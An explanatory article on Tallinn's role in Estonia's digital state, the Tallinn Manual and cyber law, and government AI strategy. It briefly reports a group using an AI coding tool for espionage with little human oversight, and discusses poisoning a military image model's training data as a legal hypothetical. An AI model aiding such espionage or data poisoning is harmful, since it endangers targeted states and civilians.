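# Tallinn's role in digital government, cyber-defence law and AI governance

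## The digital state, and the university and companies around it, from the 1990s

Tallinn is the capital of Estonia, a country of about 1.3 million people on the Baltic Sea, and nearly all the institutions associated with the Estonian digital state are based there. These include the government, parliament and the Information System Authority (RIA), which runs the IT systems that state agencies share. The city also houses the headquarters of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), which opened a year after the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, and of eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the Union's large databases for borders, visas and policing. The prime minister hosts a digital policy conference in the city, the Tallinn Digital Summit. Hardly any of this belongs to the city government, and in writing about digital policy, "Tallinn" mostly refers to national institutions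 located in the city.

Estonia built the parts of its state that now matter for AI well before it had much AI. The usual account starts in 1996, when Toomas Hendrik Ilves, then ambassador to the United States, proposed Tiger Leap, a national programme to put computers and internet connections into every school. The government launched it the next year. Ainamo, in *Coevolution of Intelligent Technologies and Social Institutions in Estonia*, a 2026 paper from the University of Tartu, reports that 4,000 teachers took its training in 1997 alone and that every school was online by 2000 at the latest. Tiger Leap seems to have helped produce a public that would use online services once they existed. Ainamo also makes a stronger claim, that the programme led to X-Road, the data-exchange layer between government databases. This is hard to believe, because X-Road went live in 2001, when many of the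 programme's pupils were still at school.

### From login to log entry

Estonia's digital state depends on the eleven-digit personal code given to each resident. The code has one digit for sex and century of birth, six for the date of birth, three that distinguish people born on the same day, and a check digit that catches typing errors. Every register files a person under the same code, so different agencies can reliably match their records on that person. Veldre (2016), in *Introduction of X-tee*, a guide for organisations about to join X-Road (X-tee in Estonian), treats this numbering of people as a founding principle of the modern e-state. The code is only an identifier. It is not secret, so knowing it does not prove who someone is.

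People prove their identity with the ID card, which Ainamo describes as compulsory since 2002. Its chip holds two private keys that never leave it. The first is for logging in. The website sends a random number, the holder types a PIN, the chip signs the number, and the website checks the signature against a certificate that carries the holder's name and personal code. The second key, behind a different PIN, is for signing documents, and its signature has the same legal force as one in ink. Because the keys are separate, logging in does not count as agreeing to anything. RIA's *Privacy policy for Web eID* (2023) covers the browser software that connects the card to websites for both purposes. People can also log in and sign from a phone with Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. Together these tools make up Estonia's digital identity, or eID.

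Separate agencies keep population and tax records in their own databases, and X-Road carries requests and responses between them. Every organisation that joins runs a Security Server, a gateway between its own systems and the public internet. According to X-Road's security specification (2019), a central server keeps the list of members and of the certificate authorities they trust, while data travel directly between the organisation requesting them and the one providing them. An agency that publishes a service on X-Road must grant access to each organisation separately before that organisation can use it.

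In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a benefit that depends on where she lives and what she earned last year. She logs in to the agency's website with her card and first PIN, which gives the agency her verified personal code. She then fills in the form and signs it with her second PIN, so she cannot later deny having signed it.

When a woman applies for a benefit, the agency uses X-Road to get her address from the population register instead of asking her for it. Nortal, a software company, uses the same query to explain X-Road to newcomers. The agency's case system sends a request with her personal code to the agency's Security Server, which signs and encrypts the request and sends it over the internet to the register's Security Server. That server verifies the sender, passes the request to the register and returns the answer by the same route. The case system then requests her income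 from the tax register and compares both answers with the conditions in the law, and the agency grants or refuses the benefit. Each exchange leaves a time-stamped record on both sides, and no central copy of her data exists.

The signature on an X-Road message belongs to an organisation. The agency's own system has to identify the official or program that made the request, and the agency may or may not include that name in it. A Security Server deletes archived log records after thirty days unless its administrator changes the setting, and the administrator is responsible for moving the archives to long-term storage. Administrators can also turn off the logging of message contents, or of messages altogether.

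The woman in the example cannot see any of these logs. She can instead use the data tracker, a page on the state portal eesti.ee that shows people who looked at their records, when and for what purpose. NIIS, the Nordic institute that maintains X-Road's code, notes that people could in theory get this information before, but only by asking for it. The tracker has existed since 2017, and Estonian officials tend to present it abroad as finished. In July 2025 President Alar Karis told a UN conference on AI that citizens "can always see when and how the personal data is accessed" (address reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue*, 2025).

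People in Estonia cannot always see who has looked at their data. In November 2026 Tähismaa (2026), in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*, counted 22 databases with a link to the tracker, about 7% of the more than 300 that ought to have one. The figure probably understates what people can see, since the 22 include the population register and health data, which are among the records people care about most. Coverage is low because joining was voluntary and took work. RIA, in *Data Tracker*, explains that it supplies a protocol but the owner of each database must build the connection.

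On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill to make the link compulsory, with a final deadline of the end of 2030, and sent it to parliament. Under the bill, the agency that asked for the data must report the query, because it knows best why it asked. People would be able to see entries for three years, but queries in a criminal investigation would appear only after the investigation ends. Liisa Pakosta, the minister for justice and digital affairs, has said the tracker has already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026).

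A month earlier, the ministry had shown that it would enforce its conditions. It had let investigators query bank data through the enforcement register on condition that account holders could see the queries from 1 October. The tax authority and the bailiffs met the deadline, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not finish their software in time, so the ministry had their access closed (Daily Baltic, *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register*, 2026).

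An earlier case involving the same register is more instructive. In the summer of 2025 Pakosta cut off the Financial Intelligence Unit's access to it after an inspection found that the unit, the state's anti-money-laundering office, had obtained bank statements without an adequate legal basis or the account holders' consent. Parliament restored the access in October 2026, this time with rules, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). The unit was a genuine state agency using an official channel, but its technical access had exceeded its legal authority.

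### What this gives an AI system

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it answer questions, translate, summarise and write code. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks on its own, such as filing a form or making a payment. A language model only produces text when it explains the rules for a benefit, but it becomes an agent if it is connected to the benefits agency's systems and told to apply for the benefit.

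Estonia is an unusually convenient place for either kind of software, because each new AI project can use existing systems for identity, data exchange and logging. If the woman in the example asks a government chatbot whether she qualifies, it can, with her permission, identify her from her login, fetch her address and income in machine-readable form, and record that it did so. In a country with paper files, the chatbot could only explain the rules. Bürokratt, the government's network of virtual assistants, depends on these existing systems.

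The data are less tidy than the reputation suggests, though. In the explanatory memorandum to the tracker bill, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, government officials Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that agencies often submit their database documentation for approval late or not at all, and frequently fail to register changes in what a database contains. An official who has worked with a register for ten years knows what a field means, but software has only the description and will misread an authentic answer if that description is out of date.

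The chain also does not ensure that a decision is correct. If the woman lost her job in January, last year's income is accurate but may be the wrong figure to use. X-Road guarantees that the answer came from the tax register and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the register is right or that the agency has applied the law properly. Even this limited guarantee depends on how members behave. Estonia's National Audit Office found that RIA and the members it examined had generally done what was needed to keep X-Road reliable. It also found that several members had skipped data service agreements or had not checked the information security of private firms when these joined, which left risks to the connected databases.

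X-Road logs what passes between organisations. It does not log an official's search of the agency's own database, or an AI model that runs inside the agency and reads the same records. In comments on the plan for the bill, the Finance Ministry's IT centre (RmIT) argues for a tracker that covers agencies' own officials as well as X-Road queries (*Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele*, 2025). The argument is stronger for AI, because software can read every record in a database overnight.

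An eID login shows that somebody used the right card or phone and the right PIN, but not that the holder understood or wanted what followed. Fraudsters exploit this gap. Estonians lost €29 million to fraud in 2025, according to RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025*. One common method was to phone people, claim to be from the Health Insurance Fund, and talk them into entering their Smart-ID codes, which produced a valid login.

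A person who hands an AI agent a logged-in session creates the same situation on purpose. The agent can do whatever the person can do in that service, and the service cannot tell the two apart. Ideally, the person could authorise the agent to renew a parking permit until Friday and do nothing else. Estonia has a central system for mandates, in which one person or company can authorise another, and the November bill extends it so that companies can consent to the sharing of their state-held data with other companies. But the parties to these mandates are people and companies. The government began to plan for software mandates only in 2026, when it proposed an agent code that would link an AI agent to the person it acts for.

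### Research in Tallinn and Tartu

Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) is best known in AI for its work on the Estonian language. Its Language Technology Laboratory builds speech recognition, which is difficult in Estonian because nouns have fourteen cases and compounds are written as single words. Many word forms therefore appear rarely or never in the recordings used to train a recogniser, and a language with about a million speakers supplies few recordings. To help gather more, a state-backed public campaign in 2022, "Donate a speech", asked people to record themselves in their own accents and dialects and made the anonymised recordings free for anyone to use. Estonian courts and the parliament now use automatic transcription.

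TalTech researchers wrote a legal study for the government's first AI strategy. The university also has a cybersecurity group, which includes Rain Ottis, a specialist in cyber conflict who came to TalTech from the Estonian Defence Forces and NATO. Ottis takes the larger risks of AI seriously. At a technology conference in Copenhagen in November 2025 (Kokkegård, 2025), he asked what role people would have if machines surpassed them in everything, and invited the audience to consider how humans, as the dominant species, have treated other species. Dan Bogdanov, chief scientific officer of the Estonian company Cybernetica, spoke next and was more optimistic, saying that AI is no terminator because people still tell it what to do. This offers little reassurance, because AI alignment researchers are unsure whether a capable system will reliably do what people tell it.

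Much of Estonia's AI research happens in Tartu, the university town in the south-east, where the University of Tartu has a language-technology group. The best recent figures cover the whole country and come from Russo, Mollins and Rispal's AI chapter in the OECD's 2026 survey of the Estonian economy. Estonian researchers published 18 papers on AI in 2015 and 292 in 2024. Per head, that puts the country above the OECD average, and citations are just above average too. Foreign co-authors took part in 73% of the papers, as one would expect for a small country, so the raw count somewhat overstates Estonia's own output. Language and linguistics remain under-researched, which is odd given how much the government says about protecting Estonian.

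Very little of this research leads to patent applications. Russo and colleagues found only one AI-related application in 2022 and 2023 combined, which they attribute to weak ties between the universities and other organisations. Patents are a poor measure of software work, but one application in two years is still low.

### The companies

Cybernetica is a partial exception to that complaint. It grew out of a research institute, has offices in Tallinn and Tartu, and helped build the digital state from early on. *A Secure and Scalable Infrastructure for Inter-Organizational Data Exchange and eGovernment Applications*, which Willemson and Ansper wrote at Cybernetica, addresses the design problem behind X-Road, which was how to let one query draw on several registers while strictly controlling who sees what and keeping the system running when one part fails. The company later turned the technology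 into a product for other governments, and by 2017 had installed it in Haiti and Namibia. Although it still builds systems for the Estonian state, it criticised the agent code in 2026.

A Swede and a Dane founded the internet-calling company Skype in 2003, but Estonian programmers wrote the software and much of the engineering stayed in Tallinn. When eBay bought Skype in 2005, a group of local engineers came away with money, experience of building a product used worldwide, and the idea that this could be done from Estonia. Taavet Hinrikus, an early employee, later co-founded the money-transfer company Wise. Jaan Tallinn, one of the original programmers (the surname is a coincidence), became one of the most important private funders of research on the dangers of advanced AI, and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United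 States. His work, which did not grow out of X-Road or the ID card, may well be the largest contribution to AI governance by anyone from the city's technology scene.

Ahti Heinla, another of Skype's programmers, co-founded Starship Technologies, whose small six-wheeled robots carry groceries and meals along pavements and steer themselves with cameras and other sensors. Starship does much of its engineering in Tallinn. Veriff, also from Tallinn, sells remote identity checks. A customer of a bank or rental service films a passport and their own face, and Veriff's models check whether the document is genuine and the face matches. Milrem Robotics builds unmanned ground vehicles for armies. AI is central to all three companies' products, but none is in the business of training general-purpose models.

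Tallinn has an active startup scene for a city of its size. Latitude59 (2025), the startup conference held there each May, announced more than 3,500 participants that year, including nearly 700 investors. Russo and colleagues count 17 venture-capital deals in Estonian AI companies in the first three quarters of 2025, worth $156 million, against 25 deals worth $314 million in the peak year of 2022. Foreign sources supplied 96% of venture investment in 2025. Recent AI investment has been concentrated in digital security, particularly in two fast-growing companies, so the sale or failure of either could visibly change the national figures.

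Russo and colleagues also measured how far ordinary businesses use AI, and here the country's reputation does only moderately well.

| Measure | Estonia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with 10 or more staff that use AI, 2025 | 23.4% | EU 20% |
| Large firms that use AI, 2025 | about 53% | Nordic leaders 75–80% |
| Information and communication firms that use AI, 2025 | 57% | EU 62%, Sweden 88% |
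| Professional, scientific and technical firms that use AI, 2025 | 52% | EU about 40% |
| LinkedIn members with AI skills, 2024 | 1.17% | Israel 2%, Luxembourg 1.4% |
| Net arrivals of AI-skilled people per 10,000 LinkedIn members, 2024 | 0.1 | OECD 0.8 |

The overall share of firms using AI rose quickly from about 14% within a year. But the information and communication sector, for which Estonia is known abroad, uses AI less than its EU counterpart. Russo and colleagues suspect this is because it consists largely of small service providers. Estonian firms that use AI apply it mainly to marketing and administration, and less than the EU average to production or research. Estonia's good digital state has not obviously made the wider economy more productive. Labour productivity fell from about 89% of the EU average in 2021 to 79% in 2025, which Russo and colleagues attribute partly to the downturn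 and high inflation.

International databases list no large language model built in Estonia. Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, lists over 1,300 with some training in Estonian but only 99 tailored to it, which developers made by retraining models from other languages. Russo and colleagues are unsure how much this matters for a small country where so many people speak English. Their doubt seems fair, because adapting an existing model is cheap and the results may be good enough. The lack of hardware is harder to dismiss. Estonia has no supercomputer or large cluster of AI chips of its own and relies on a share in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. The state has promised to keep its registers under its own control, but it will sooner or later want to run AI models on them, and for now it would have to do the heaviest of that computing abroad. The justice and digital ministry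 has plans for an "AI gigafactory" in Estonia for this purpose.

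## The Tallinn Manual, NATO's cyber-defence centre and AI in armed conflict, 2007 to 2026

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Riots followed, and over about three weeks floods of junk traffic made the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers slow or unreachable. The disruption was serious because Estonians already did much of their banking and paperwork online. Estonian officials blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and nobody has publicly proved that the Russian state directed the attackers. Because the attacks killed no one and broke no equipment, it was also unclear whether international law treated them as anything more than a crime.

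Estonia had proposed a NATO centre for cyber defence a few years earlier, and the attacks strengthened its case. NATO accredited the centre, the CCDCOE, in 2008. But it is outside NATO's command structure and receives no NATO money, according to the introduction to its best-known publication, Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013). The governments that choose to join pay for it, and in 2013 there were eleven, including Estonia, Germany and the United States. NATO makes policy only when all its member governments agree, and they do not vote on what the centre publishes, so its books have only the authority of the people who wrote them.

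### How the experts wrote the Manual

In 2009 the centre invited a group of international lawyers, led by Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, to work out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. They covered the law on when states may use force and international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. No treaty dealt with cyber warfare directly. Much of the relevant law is custom, which binds states because they generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. Few governments had then spoken publicly about cyber operations, so the experts had little evidence of that belief, which lawyers call *opinio juris*.

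The experts wrote short "black-letter" rules and adopted each one only if they all agreed on the wording. The commentary under each rule gives its legal basis and records every reasonable view that came up, without naming who held it. Because every rule needed unanimous agreement, the experts wrote broad rules where the evidence was thin and left the hard questions to the commentary. For example, they all agreed that nobody may launch cyberattacks against civilians, but they disagreed about which operations count as attacks.

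The 2013 edition of the Tallinn Manual has 95 rules and deals almost entirely with war, so an episode like the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia fell mostly outside it. The second edition, written by nineteen experts and published in 2017, has 154 rules and adds peacetime law, including sovereignty, human rights and a state's responsibility for hackers who act on its behalf. The CCDCOE notes that both editions represent the views of the experts who wrote them, not those of NATO, the centre or any state.

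The centre is sponsoring a third edition, again under Schmitt. When he took the job, he said in a statement published by the University of Reading that states had begun to take public positions on the law and that the Manual had to keep up with them. In February 2022, officials at the first of four workshops in Tallinn heard that the plan was to consult states in 2024 and 2025, finish the manuscript in 2026 and publish in 2027. The record of that meeting, in the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023), describes the planned result as "academic work, not law". Outside specialists were still contributing text on the peaceful settlement of disputes in June 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025). In 2026, the Just Security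 biography of Marko Milanovic, the project's co-general editor, still listed it as ongoing.

### When is a cyber operation an attack?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, counts as an attack any act of violence against the enemy, offensive or defensive. A great deal depends on this definition. Anyone who launches an attack may aim only at military objectives, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target. These duties do not apply in the same way to an operation that falls short of an attack. (Whether a state has suffered an "armed attack" and may use force in self-defence is a separate question.)

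Rule 92 of the 2017 edition defines a cyberattack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. All the experts accepted that much. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, sets out the wider range of opinion in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), written after CyCon, the CCDCOE's yearly conference on cyber conflict.

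A hypothetical case shows where the views differ. An army trains an image-recognition model to find armoured vehicles in drone footage. During a war, its enemy corrupts the stored training data. No computer breaks and the model keeps running, but it makes more mistakes after its next round of training.

| View | What makes a cyber operation an attack | Support | Is the corruption of the training data an attack? |
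|---|---|---|---|
| No violence | Nothing, because code is not violence in itself | No state in public | No |
| Physical harm | Expected injury, death or physical damage | All the Manual's experts | Only if the model's mistakes will foreseeably cause such harm |
| Replacement | Loss of function that requires new physical parts | Most of the experts | Not on this ground |
| Loss of function | Disabling a system, even if nothing breaks | A minority of the experts; some states | Arguably |
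| Data | Corrupting or destroying data, even if the system still works | Several states, more recently | Probably |

Under the physical-harm view, whether the operation is an attack depends on the kind of mistake it causes the model to make. If the model starts to miss tanks, the operation has hurt nobody. But if it starts to mistake buses for tanks, and the army uses it to choose targets, passengers' deaths are foreseeable and the operation may be an attack even under Rule 92. The enemy could reply that the army had its own duty to check before firing on the bus. Officials at the fourth Tallinn workshop, in March 2023, struggled with such chains of cause and effect and agreed only that each case needs its own assessment.

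The loss-of-function view leaves room for argument because the model still works in a sense, but an army that can no longer trust it and withdraws it has lost its use. The officials in Tallinn were divided even on a simpler case, an operation that disables online banking.

Those who think that data can be an "object", and so can be attacked, disagree about which data count. In the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, reports on a November 2025 workshop of lawyers and technical specialists. Some experts separate "content data", which would include training data, from "process data", which would include the model, so the legal answer could depend on which kind the enemy altered. Others would protect only essential data. Klonowska considers this impractical, partly because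 it is hard to determine when data stop being essential.

If the operation is an attack, it may still be lawful, since the training data of a military targeting model are a military objective. But the enemy would have to verify that it had found the right data and check whether civilian systems also learn from them. It would have to estimate how many civilians the model's new mistakes might kill, and call off the operation if the number was excessive. If it could make the model either miss tanks or fire on buses, it would have to choose the former. If the operation is not an attack, the enemy must still take "constant care" to spare civilians, a much vaguer duty than estimating likely deaths. Hospitals and aid organisations also keep their special protection.

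The choice of view matters more when the data are civilian. If data count as an object, an enemy that wiped a benefits register would be attacking a civilian object, which IHL forbids. Under Rule 92, wiping the register might not count as an attack. At the March 2023 workshop, officials discussed whether deaths would be foreseeable in an operation against the ID-card system of a country whose hospitals depend on it, as Estonia's do.

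One participant there worried that if corrupting data is an attack, and an attack by one state on another begins an armed conflict, then many of the incidents that states now treat as crime or espionage would have started wars. This worry helps explain why many governments are cautious about a broad definition. Even so, most of the officials seem to have accepted by the end that at least some kinds of data are objects. The officials came from the CCDCOE's member and partner states but spoke informally, and the discussion bound no government.

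Ukraine has had to settle the question for practical purposes. In the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026), Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the international law division of Ukraine's defence ministry, describes an internal Green Paper. The ministry counts an operation as an attack if it causes injury, death or physical damage, or a loss of function serious enough to require new physical components. Zavorotko presents this as a middle position between the majority of the Manual's experts and a broader reading. According to Liivoja, most of the experts treated the need for new components as damage, so Ukraine's position is closer to the Manual than she suggests.

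Zavorotko's test case is the December 2023 cyberattack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days. She thinks it can plausibly count as an attack under the Green Paper, though none of the effects she lists is a broken component. The better argument may be that the operation also disabled air-raid alert relays, since people who do not hear a warning are more likely to die.

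### What AI changes

Most participants in Klonowska's workshop, organised by the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy, concluded that AI does not call for a new body of law. AI makes cyber operations harder to detect, larger and available to more people, but the kind of harm they can do has not changed. Some participants were less sure, because AI capabilities are changing quickly and there may come to be more operations than states can defend against. Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák (2026), lawyers connected with the CCDCOE, take a similar view to the majority. In *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, they argue that the law remains valid but AI changes the conditions in which it has to be applied. They are editing a book on the subject for Oxford University Press as part of the centre's research on AI.

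Speed is the clearest example of a changed condition. Under IHL, commanders must act as a reasonable commander would in the circumstances, and a commander with seconds to act can take fewer precautions than one with a day. It may therefore sometimes be lawful to act on a machine's output without checking it. This reasoning makes sense in an emergency, but an army that keeps buying faster systems could use it to excuse itself from the duty to check. Klonowska reports a related concern that people will skip the check out of habit even when they have time.

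Jeff Biller, who teaches cyber law at the US Air Force Academy, predicts in the Lieber Institute's *The Law of Cyber Operations* (2026) that legal review will move to the design and testing of AI systems. Lawyers would approve broad categories of capability instead of each operation, and accountability would shift from operators to commanders and designers.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *New Technologies, Armed Conflict, and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), Maria Tolppa, a researcher in the CCDCOE's law branch, argues that an adequate review of an AI system would cover its data, its operators, its foreseeable failures and its vulnerability to manipulation. She also wants retraining to trigger a new assessment where it may change performance. A review done before the enemy corrupted the image-recognition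 model's training data, for example, would not cover the model that the army used afterwards. Anke Allenhöfer, another speaker at CyCon 2026, would write such requirements into procurement contracts, so that the army keeps access to test results and update histories that the manufacturer might otherwise withhold.

Tolppa is also sceptical of the common assurance that a human will stay "in the loop". A person who approves targets is a useful check only if they have the time, information, understanding and authority to reject what the system recommends. Many operations at the speeds Biller expects would not meet these conditions. A model's output may show that a figure resembles a soldier, but not always whether that soldier is wounded or surrendering, and a precise confidence score can make a wrong answer harder to question.

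Attribution was the problem in 2007, and AI probably makes it worse. Governments can sometimes identify who was responsible. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, and a German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. Zavorotko recalls that more than twenty governments publicly blamed Russia. Corrupted training data would be harder to trace, because one model's output may feed several others before anyone notices a fault. Commercial AI tools also increase the number of possible suspects. On the second day of the November 2025 workshop, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool for espionage with little human supervision.

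AI also makes it harder to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because armies rely on private engineers to maintain it. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Most of the workshop's participants thought that someone who has built an AI cyber tool but no longer controls it has stopped taking part, like a civilian who has planted a bomb and left. They disagreed about engineers whom companies send to work alongside troops. Some thought these engineers take part only while they are changing the system, and others thought they do so for as long as they are available to change it, which could be an entire contract.

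AI systems will themselves be targets, and civilians may be harmed as a result. Gary Corn, writing in the symposium that Wobma and colleagues introduced, examines AI systems built to deceive enemy sensors. He thinks existing international humanitarian law covers these systems, but warns that such deception may contribute to mistaken strikes.

### Who makes the law

A group of experts cannot make international law on behalf of states. Schmitt concedes in the first edition of the Tallinn Manual that it would be an exaggeration to treat every assertion in it as settled law. The experts regularly consulted the military manuals of only four countries, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, so a government elsewhere might well ask whose custom the book describes.

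Defenders of the Manual can answer that states have begun to interpret the law themselves, since many governments have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. Liivoja argues that these positions help to interpret treaties and count as *opinio juris*, and that they matter more because a new treaty is unrealistic for now. The CCDCOE encourages governments to write them. Ágnes Kasper, its head of law, co-wrote a 176-page guide to writing them with support from the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries, according to ComplexDiscovery's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook*. The centre is also a partner in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of hypothetical cases and national positions. Ukraine's Green Paper draws on both the Manual and the positions in the Toolkit, which is good evidence that the experts' work reaches people who have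 to apply the law.

This answer is only partly convincing. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts 37 states with published positions, less than a fifth of the UN's membership. Biller finds that in 2025 governments kept affirming that IHL applies to cyber operations while declining to explain what counts as an attack. He thinks many prefer this ambiguity because it lets them disrupt an enemy's civilian services without clearly breaking a rule. Growing support for treating data as an object shows that some states are willing to be specific, but the states with the most active cyber forces have the least reason to join them.

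### Locked Shields and the digital emblem

The CCDCOE also runs exercises, the largest of which is Locked Shields. It began in 2010 with four nations, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The centre holds it every year but cancelled the 2020 edition because of the pandemic. In April 2026, more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part in 16 teams, most of them working from their own countries. Over two days they defended the networks of an invented ally, Berylia, against about 8,000 simulated attacks. The targets included power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and a new election system, according to the CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The teams also had to handle legal questions, digital forensics and public communication. TalTech was one of the exercise's partners.

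The organisers have released few details about AI in the exercise. The CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) lists "AI-driven narratives" among that year's new features, and in 2026 the centre reported only that AI was part of several key components. After the 2026 exercise, a representative of the centre told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, that large language models with few restrictions were "a massive force multiplier" for attackers and defenders alike, and that nothing like them had existed in their current form a year earlier. This is an organiser's impression and not a measurement, but the organisers watch many teams face the same attacks.

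Crossed Swords, a smaller CCDCOE exercise, trains the attacking side. In 2025 it included a test of a digital version of the red cross that marks ambulances and field hospitals. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) leads the project, which would let military medical services and other authorised medical units mark their servers and networks as protected. Attackers must be able to check for the mark without revealing themselves, or they would have a reason not to check. Medical units must be able to switch the mark off if it starts to attract hostile attention. In July 2026 the project began a new phase, intended to move it from concept to real-world testing and adoption.

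The emblem still needs a legal basis. States could adopt a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions, as they did in 2005 for the red crystal emblem, or use a simplified procedure to amend a technical annex to Additional Protocol I. Liivoja is fairly hopeful because the emblem would only make existing protection visible. For the same reason, it would leave out much health data, since IHL does not allow every clinic or aid organisation to display the red cross. The project's supporters may find it harder to win backing if they are frank about this limit, but otherwise many hospitals and charities will expect protection they will not get.

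## Government AI from the Kratt strategy to Bürokratt and EU border systems, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 the Estonian government asked a group of officials, researchers and company representatives to plan how the country should use AI. Siim Sikkut, the economy ministry's senior IT official, chaired it. The group called an AI application a "kratt", after a creature of Estonian folklore that does its master's chores but becomes dangerous if he neglects it. In its May 2019 report, the group defined a kratt narrowly, as a practical application of AI that performs a specific function (Estonia's AI Taskforce, 2019). The term therefore excluded any system able to do whatever a person can.

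By then public bodies were using or testing sixteen kratts. The agricultural agency monitored farm subsidies partly by checking satellite images to see whether meadows had been mown. The police predicted where highway patrols would be needed, and the city of Tallinn measured traffic with cameras. None of these systems made decisions by itself.

The taskforce found that a lack of knowledge and experience was holding agencies back. Officials did not know what to order, and one agency delayed a project because it could not find a common definition of "kratt" and "machine learning". Agencies also feared that they would have to repay EU grants if a project failed. The report therefore proposed many small experiments across government instead of a few priority areas. It estimated the cost of reaching 50 kratts by the end of 2020 at €7–8 million. An existing scheme offered up to €100,000 for a trial,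 with no repayment if the trial failed. For companies, the taskforce proposed grants of up to €50,000 for a pilot and €200,000 for a product, and it wanted about €5 million over four years for university teaching. The government adopted its first AI strategy that July.

Two more plans followed, for 2022–2023 and 2024–2026. The current plan also covers computing power, Estonian-language technology and public information about the algorithms that agencies use, according to the *Report on auditing discrimination and bias within Estonian public sector ADM systems* (2026), published on the Estonian equality commissioner's website. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) The National Audit Office (Riigikontroll) notes in its *Ülevaade tehisintellekti lahenduste loomisest avaliku sektori asutustes* (2025) that the plans' themes have hardly changed, that the government has put off some goals,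 such as shared infrastructure for AI, and that the economy ministry never reported whether it had carried out the plans. Larger projects depend on EU money, but the state budget usually has to pay for their upkeep.

The number of kratts in Estonia is hard to establish. The government's public list had over 130 in 2025, and the bias audit gives a figure of over 140 for 2024. But the list had gone two or three years without an update and included systems that agencies had retired. Several specialists told Riigikontroll that many entries were not AI, because they could not learn from data. Riigikontroll's own survey, answered by 48 of 58 public bodies, found fewer than 30 in active use. Riigikontroll concluded that most systems were still in testing and did not yet bring significant savings, better services or faster decisions. In the same survey, 35 bodies said they were using or had used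 ChatGPT. Officials seem to have taken up AI faster through commercial products than through the state's own programme. The survey dates from early 2025 at the latest, so use of both has probably grown since.

One of the more consequential kratts is OTT, which the Unemployment Insurance Fund uses to estimate how likely a jobseeker is to find work and then lose it again. Developers trained it on five years of records, including gender, education, work history and health restrictions. A counsellor sees the estimate and the factors behind it and decides what help to offer, but a low score could still affect how much effort the counsellor puts into a client. The bias auditors interviewed experts about OTT and two other systems. The experts knew their fields well, but questions about discrimination appeared to be new to them.

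### The "Kratt law"

The taskforce also concluded that Estonia did not need a separate "Kratt law" and that AI systems should not have legal personality. Its lawyers argued that kratts are tools that carry out human intentions, even when people give them a lot of freedom, so existing law can hold the user responsible. Making the software a legal person would create "illusionary legal certainty" without settling who is liable. A public body that causes harm with a kratt should answer for it and should not be able to blame the developer or faulty data.

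This rule is sensible, and it still works for an AI agent whose user cannot foresee each step it takes. The taskforce also opposed a central register of autonomous systems as premature regulation. The government seems to have moved away from that position in 2026, when it proposed the agent code.

The justice ministry attempted a narrower law. Härmand (2023) recounts in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* that the ministry drafted a plan to protect fundamental rights and make automated decisions by public bodies more transparent. A bill to amend the law on administrative procedure followed, but it stalled in parliament. Ivo Pilving, a Supreme Court judge, had meanwhile concluded that Estonia's rules on state liability were already well suited to automated decisions.

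Discrimination law has a more obvious gap, because the Equal Treatment Act does not cover age or disability discrimination in services, including public services. The constitution forbids such discrimination, but the bias auditors say that in practice a person cannot pursue a case without a specific rule in ordinary law. A draft equality act would require authorities to respect equal treatment when they design algorithmic systems, though the auditors found it too abstract to guide agencies.

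### The robot judge

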